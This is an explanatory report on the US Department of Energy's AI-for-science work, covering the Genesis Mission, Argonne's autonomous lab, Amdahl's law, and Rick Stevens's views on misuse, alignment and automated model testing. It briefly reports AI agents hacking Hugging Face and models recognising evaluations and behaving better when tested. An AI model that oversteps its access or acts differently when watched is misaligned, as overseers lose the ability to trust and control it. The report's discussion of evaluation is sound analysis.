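The laboratories also made agreements with companies whose best models are closed. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. On 28 February about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. They brought more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 responses. A Brookhaven researcher later derived a new equation for a model of magnetism with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, despite what the researcher called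 "quite a few errors" in its responses. In December 2025 DOE signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to work on the Genesis Mission.

This kind of access is now common. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) ran its tests with models accessed through Oak Ridge's Azure OpenAI service and the American Science Cloud, the Genesis Mission's shared computing platform.

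The Venado agreement weakens the security part of Stevens's 2023 case for building models in-house. Such agreements also make laboratories dependent on companies, which can withdraw a model or change its terms. Outsiders usually cannot examine the model's training data. The companies benefit too. One stated aim of the February event was to help OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models.

Specialised models such as AERIS are a stronger argument for in-house work. AERIS generates a range of possible forecasts from the present state of the atmosphere. Its developers found that it beat the main European ensemble forecast over the medium range, competed with Google DeepMind's GenCast, and remained stable for up to 90 days. A national laboratory can therefore train a first-rate scientific model. But AERIS learned from a public European weather record that Google also used for GenCast, so at least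 in weather, a company was willing to do the same work.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets in one platform, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, heads the mission. Oak Ridge leads the American Science Cloud. Stevens leads the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which is supposed to build "self-improving AI models" from DOE's data and expertise.

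DOE's first awards, in December 2025, totaled $320 million, of which Argonne received $30 million for ModCon (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The original FASST bill had proposed $2.4 billion a year.

The Department of Energy then published 26 scientific and technological challenges in February 2026 (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). It selected nearly 300 projects in July. Another 18 awards in October brought the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

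The sums in the news are harder to reconcile. Tech Policy Press gave a figure of $293 million in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, while Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. The larger figure evidently covers much more than the project grants, and it is unclear from that figure how much of the money is new.

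The mission is also getting its own computers. In October 2025 DOE announced two for Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and Solstice, with 100,000. Their combined rating of 2,200 AI exaflops is more than twice what Stevens had wanted for FASST by 2030. But that rating is for calculations with four-bit numbers, and the processors run several times slower at the higher precision most training needs.

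Genesis keeps FASST's combination of data, computing, models and applications, and it still aims to learn from the laboratories' unpublished data, as Stevens hoped. It replaces his schedule for a dozen DOE foundation models by 2030 with a goal for research productivity, and it gives companies a larger role. In the summer of 2026, DOE and Arcee AI, an American developer of models with downloadable weights, invited universities, laboratories and companies to contribute data and tests to the Genesis-Science-1 project. Argonne hosts the portal for contributions. This arrangement lets DOE supply what the companies lack without training every model itself.

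Much of the platform is still at an early stage. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), a hackathon in October 2026 aimed to give each award team "a strong starting point" for connecting its work to the platform. Gil had told FedScoop that the department would demonstrate a minimum viable product during the year.

### Is the money coming from other research?

Some critics say that DOE has taken money from its existing research to pay for Genesis. Gil disputed this in a November 2026 interview, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A list of Genesis awards can't settle the question, because a new award may replace an old grant to the same laboratory. Settling it requires checking how the budgets of DOE's other science programmes changed.

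The wider complaint is that the administration promotes AI for science while cutting science elsewhere. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. This criticism would stand even if Gil were right about his own department, because an AI model for biology still depends on people who run biological experiments, and many of them rely on other agencies for grants.

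Gil wants Congress to increase research funding and pass a bipartisan law making Genesis permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). FASST failed to get this kind of support from Congress.

### An autonomous laboratory at Argonne

Faster models will do less for science if every experiment still has to wait for a person. Polybot, at Argonne's Center for Nanoscale Materials, is meant to remove that wait. It makes thin films of conductive plastics for uses such as flexible electronics. How a film is made affects its quality, and there are nearly a million possible combinations of settings.

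In each cycle, the software chooses a recipe, and robots mix the polymer solution, spread it into a film and treat it. Instruments then measure the film's conductivity, and image analysis checks it for defects. The results go into a statistical model that predicts how untried recipes would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The software picks the next recipes by Bayesian optimisation, which weighs how well a recipe is likely to perform against how much testing it might improve the model.

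Polybot searched seven processing settings at once for combinations that would both raise conductivity and reduce defects. In 2025 its team reported recipes for transparent films with an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre, which is high for this kind of material. The team also learned which settings mattered most. Polybot's autonomy was narrow, because people still chose the material, the settings and the goals.

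Genesis is paying for more laboratories of this type. OPAL, a project of four national laboratories, will connect computational protein design to robotic testing. Another project, RoSA, records how scientists do laboratory tasks so that robots can learn them.

### A century's progress in ten years

Stevens's forecast of a century's progress in ten years amounts to science going ten times faster. Genesis has the more modest official goal of doubling productivity. A rule from his own field helps to show how far apart these are. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job:

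overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI makes 80 weeks of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 20.8 weeks and is 4.8 times faster. Even if AI cut the 80 weeks to zero, the project would be only five times faster.

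| Share of the work that AI makes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 91% | 10.1 |
| 99% | 50.3 |

AI could therefore meet the Genesis goal by transforming about half of a typical project, but to meet Stevens's forecast it would have to transform about nine-tenths, including much of the physical work. AERIS produces forecasts 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional simulations, but a project that spends a fifth of its time on field measurements would finish hardly any sooner with the higher speedup than with the lower one.

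The law assumes that the work stays the same, but AI may change it. A good model can rule out most candidates before anyone makes them, and agents can work on many projects at once. Both could raise a field's output by more than the table shows. But parallel projects still compete for the same X-ray sources and robots, and software cannot speed up some experiments, such as a test of how a reactor material ages, which may need years of radiation.

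The forecast is most believable for work done almost entirely on computers, such as the mathematical proofs of October 2026. For the materials, energy and biology projects that make up most of DOE's portfolio, a doubling looks achievable, but a tenfold gain would need autonomous laboratories much more general than Polybot. Stevens did not say how to measure a century's progress, so even in 2033, ten years after his testimony, people could disagree about whether he was right.

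## Misuse, alignment and the laboratories as testers of AI models

Stevens expects AI to help scientists, but also people who want to do harm. At the 2023 Senate hearing he warned of new weapons, and said nobody yet knew how to make models reliably do what people want. He proposed research on that problem and a programme of automated testing, in which DOE's laboratories would use supercomputers and AI to examine other organisations' models. Argonne has since built some of the tests. They work best on questions with known answers, and are much weaker at showing that a model is safe.

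### The threats he lists

In his written testimony, Stevens said that AI amplifies human skills for both good and bad purposes. He wrote that "a small group working in secret with sufficiently powerful AI tools" could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Scientists had until then usually heard about new models quickly, but he expected some groups to build future ones in secret.

Stevens gave a longer account in the slides for his May 2024 talk, where he divided the risks into two lists:

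- for society in general: disinformation and deepfakes, surveillance and loss of privacy, social and behavioural engineering, bias and discrimination, and market manipulation
- for global security: autonomous weapons and swarms, new biological agents, nuclear proliferation, new approaches to chemical weapons, and faster cyberwarfare

These were probably the department's lists as much as his own. Turk had named nearly all the same risks eight months earlier in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023). Most are things people might do with AI. Neither list includes an AI system that pursues its own goals and resists correction, the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most. Stevens came closer to it when he talked about alignment.

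### How far a chatbot gets an attacker

Manchin opened the 2023 hearing by describing an exercise at MIT in which students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and ways around the students' lack of laboratory skill. Manchin asked what DOE could do about this and whether anyone could still contain the technology.

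Stevens said that within a few years everyone would have a powerful AI assistant in their pocket, and some people would use it to do harm. He said the government had to learn to reduce such uses, detect them and limit the damage, through laws or technical means, "before something dramatically bad happens".

Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer then at Georgetown University, added the caveat that many steps separate a genetic sequence from large-scale harm, with a lot of "biology that has to go on in between", according to Rev's transcript. She and her colleagues were studying those steps.

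She was right that the exercise showed only that the students could obtain information. They did not make anything, and an hour of chat shows little about whether they could have. A better test would give practical laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with AI and one without, and compare how far each got. But the gap she described may narrow. Models can help a novice work out why an experiment failed, and the autonomous laboratories that Stevens wants would have robots do some of the skilled work. So controlling who can use those laboratories is part of the same problem.

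In 2025, the National Academies reviewed AI in biotechnology and concluded that it could strengthen biosecurity but that misuse would require monitoring and mitigation (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*).

### Alignment as an unsolved problem

Stevens told Manchin that the country had to work out how to assess the risks of models at scale and how to align them with human values. "We don't know how to do it," he said of alignment, and by "we" he meant companies, laboratories and universities. He called alignment a fundamental research task.

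In 2024 Stevens said that a trustworthy scientific model should respect human values and operational limits, obey the known laws of physics, give reproducible results, keep restricted information private and explain its reasoning. Some of these goals are much easier to check than others. A program can test whether a predicted reaction conserves energy, but it has no comparable formula for human values. A model could also get all its physics right and still help someone design a weapon.

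In his testimony, Stevens proposed research into mathematical methods, testing protocols and ways to avoid harmful behaviour in future systems, with human oversight from the start. He did not say which alignment method he thought would work.

His view that the problem was unsolved has held up. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, some researchers were still warning that companies were racing ahead while safety measures lagged.

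### Using AI to test AI

Stevens argued for automated testing because there were too many AI models for human reviewers to keep up with. In 2023 he told the senators that more than 100 large language models were in circulation in China and more than 1,000 in the United States. By May 2024 he put the number at over 600,000 worldwide, though only a handful were large. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had written a framework for managing AI risk, but Stevens said the process depended mainly on human reviewers.

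An automated test starts with a model and a set of tasks. The laboratory either runs the model on its own computers or sends requests to the developer's service. Stevens wanted tests on dangerous subjects done in secure facilities, because the right answers may be classified. Software turns each task into a prompt and spreads thousands of prompts across many processors. It then compares the replies with known answers or has a second model grade them. The laboratory ends up with scores for the model's skills and risks, ideally with a measure of how certain each score is.

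Under this proposal DOE would develop the methods and make them available to regulators. It would not itself decide which models companies could release.

Argonne has built software of this kind, called STaR (Skills, Trust, and Reliability). *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) reported trial runs on Polaris, one of the laboratory's supercomputers, with safety tests in eight categories. The simpler tests took about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the most demanding took up to 24 hours.

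These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. If all eight tests took the full 24 hours, one model would need:

8 × 24 = 192 processor-hours

A thousand processors could then test 1,000 models in 192 hours, or eight days. Testing all 600,000 would take about 13 years. Most of those models are small and would need much less time, but the laboratories would still have to choose which ones to test thoroughly.

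The results also show why a single safety score would be misleading. The larger of two Llama 2 models scored 54 on machine ethics and the smaller scored 41, but the larger model did slightly worse on fairness.

### Argonne's tests for scientific assistants

EAIRA stands for "Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants". It came out of the AuroraGPT project. Franck Cappello and Sandeep Madireddy led the paper, and Stevens is the last of its 26 authors. The team combined four kinds of test, because a model that recalls facts well may still be poor at research:

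| Method | How it works | An early result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Software checks answers across a wide field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85% of 4,425 astronomy questions correctly |
| Open responses | The model writes code or explains a process | The best models fully solved 7.7% of 80 scientific coding problems |
| Lab-style experiments | An expert works through a research problem with several models and grades every reply | GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the central idea of a recent computing paper; o1-preview needed one |
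| Field-style experiments | Software analyses scientists' ordinary conversations with a model | 51% of researchers compared o1-preview to a PhD student or postdoc, but only 21% found its solutions notably novel |

The models tested date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's, so the methods are of more lasting interest than the scores. The lab-style experiments gave the most detailed picture, but two researchers could take five or six hours to compare models on one task. Much of the testing closest to real research therefore still depends on the human labour that Stevens wanted to avoid.

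ChemRisk, a part of EAIRA that deals directly with misuse, tests a model's knowledge relevant to explosives. Argonne developed it with experts at Lawrence Livermore. It uses proxies, which are safer questions that indicate a dangerous skill without asking for a weapon. For example, a model has to predict the density of a crystal, because denser materials often make more powerful explosives.

On part of the ChemRisk benchmark, GPT-4o scored 40 percent in molecular design and o1 scored 100 percent. Both scored 60 percent in synthesis. A high score is both an achievement and a concern, because the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or an attacker. ChemRisk measures only what a model can do, so a regulator would need a separate test of whether the model would refuse to help an attacker.

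### Where automated testing can fail

At the hearing, Stevens said that testing would let the government say "this model is safe, it doesn't know how to build a pandemic". No set of questions can establish that, because a test can find a dangerous ability its designers thought to look for, but a good result doesn't establish what the model can do outside the test. Stevens recognised part of this problem in 2024, when he listed how to assess unexpected new abilities as an open question.

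A model's performance can also depend on how a question is written. Chemists can write the same molecule in several forms of a standard text notation. When Cappello and colleagues switched forms without changing the molecule, GPT-4's performance generally fell. A model that fails a dangerous question in one form might therefore answer it in another. Developers can also train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without improving its ability. Argonne plans to keep perhaps 70 percent of its new questions private.

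AI graders also make mistakes. They tend to favour long answers, answers presented first and answers they wrote themselves, and they have trouble grading mathematics. Cappello and colleagues had one model rate the quality of proposed test questions, then used its ratings to predict whether human reviewers would accept each question. The predictions were right 72 percent of the time. People had accepted 254 of the 317 questions they had assessed, or 80 percent, so on the same mix, predicting that every question would be accepted would have been more accurate. The human reviewers agreed with each other on only 61 percent of the questions that several of them had checked.

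A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes produce text during an evaluation saying that it looks like a test. A good score may therefore not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use, and faster computers do not help with this problem.

### What DOE and the laboratories did next

At the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington asked how DOE and NIST could work together on risk assessment. Stevens said the conversations were going well and that NIST had joined working groups set up by the laboratories. In February 2025, however, EAIRA still described a collaboration with NIST on proxy tests as future work, so shared tests were taking longer than his answer had suggested.

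President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required DOE to develop tools to find out whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other security threats, and guardrails to reduce those risks. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would lead the work on weapons of mass destruction. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but DOE did not need it to test models.

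Work on nuclear risks began before the executive order. Turk told the Senate in September 2023 that the weapons laboratories were studying how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices, and that NNSA was working with companies to analyse their models' outputs and develop safeguards. This work continued after the order was revoked. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

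Stevens had a more limited role in this. He argued publicly for testing at scale, and his directorate at Argonne helped develop methods for it. NNSA and its laboratories are responsible for the nuclear work, and his testimony is not evidence that he directed it.

### Can DOE be a neutral tester?

Stevens argued that a government regulating AI would need expertise independent of the industry, and that DOE could supply it as a "trusted neutral party". Secrecy strengthens his case, because a company cannot easily write a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge when most of its staff cannot legally know the answers. Turk made a similar point about threats known only to the intelligence agencies.

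DOE's neutrality is harder to defend. ModCon, the consortium Stevens leads, builds and evaluates scientific models, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Power Magazine (2026) reported that the Genesis Mission has 27 industrial partners, including Nvidia, Oracle and AMD. The laboratories also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory has a reason not to publish damaging results about a company's model if it depends on that model, and a reason to publish them if it is building a rival.

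This conflict comes partly from the expertise that testing requires, because people who have trained a large model know better where to look for its faults. It does not show that any laboratory has softened a test. DOE could reduce the problem by assigning the tests to staff who neither build models nor negotiate with their makers, and by letting NIST or another outside body repeat them. Stevens's proposal for partnerships with other agencies would allow this, but he did not explain how he would keep the testers separate.

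### Watermarks and authentic sources

At the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii described false posts after the Maui wildfires that discouraged people from seeking federal aid. To counter disinformation, Stevens recommended better detection, enforcement of existing laws and watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI output that software can recognise. He also wanted marks on official news, so that a computer could identify it as "true and correct information".

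Senator Angus King of Maine objected to part of this approach. "I don't want the government deciding what's true and not true," he said. He preferred labels that tell people when AI made something, and asked whether Congress could require platforms to use them.

Stevens replied that the technique for watermarking existed, but that companies would have to agree on a common method and the government would have to enforce it. Even then, he thought the approach was flawed, because hundreds or thousands of systems would eventually generate content, and many would be open models from abroad, beyond the reach of US law. Their output would carry no watermark and might pass for genuine. He therefore wanted to authenticate real material "down to the source". A recording of a real meeting, for example, would carry a tag, though the tag would not show whether what people said at the meeting was true.

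That was a better answer than the one he had given Hirono, because it did not treat an official mark as proof of truth. A digital signature is one way to show who vouches for a recording and that it is unaltered. A camera or publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If someone changes the file, the check fails. Readers still have to judge the content for themselves.

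But most genuine photographs and recordings have no signature, so the lack of one proves little. A witness to a disaster may not have the equipment to sign a recording, and a dissident may not want to be identified. Signatures would help most with official announcements, such as the disaster advice in Hirono's example.

### Risk against advantage

By May 2024 Stevens thought the government had put too much emphasis on reducing AI's risks and too little on investing in its advantages. The 2023 executive order only partly supports this view, because it also directed DOE to work with companies and universities on foundation models for science, energy and security. Stevens quoted that instruction in the slides where he made the criticism. His case was stronger on spending, since an executive order cannot provide new money and Congress never funded FASST.

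His own plan focused mostly on gaining an advantage. Its yearly targets included no number for safety tests, and he put the lists of risks in a backup section near the end of the slides. AuroraGPT did have one working group on evaluation, including safety, and another whose work included alignment.

The complaint is also in some tension with his earlier Senate testimony, in which he treated risk reduction as a source of advantage. He wrote that whoever led the world in understanding and mitigating AI's risks would shape the conditions in which the United States and its allies worked. On that view, money for testing is a strategic investment. It also pays for many of the things that model building needs, including secure computers and skilled staff.

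Public statements about risk by Stevens from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. EAIRA is the clearest example, but it is the work of a large team. In a March 2026 interview he compared the urgency of the Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project and cited growing global competition, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. The organisers of his online talk that February, *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), advertised it as an account of how to build the "brain" of modern research. Both were occasions to promote a new programme, so they are weak evidence of whether his views on risk have changed.
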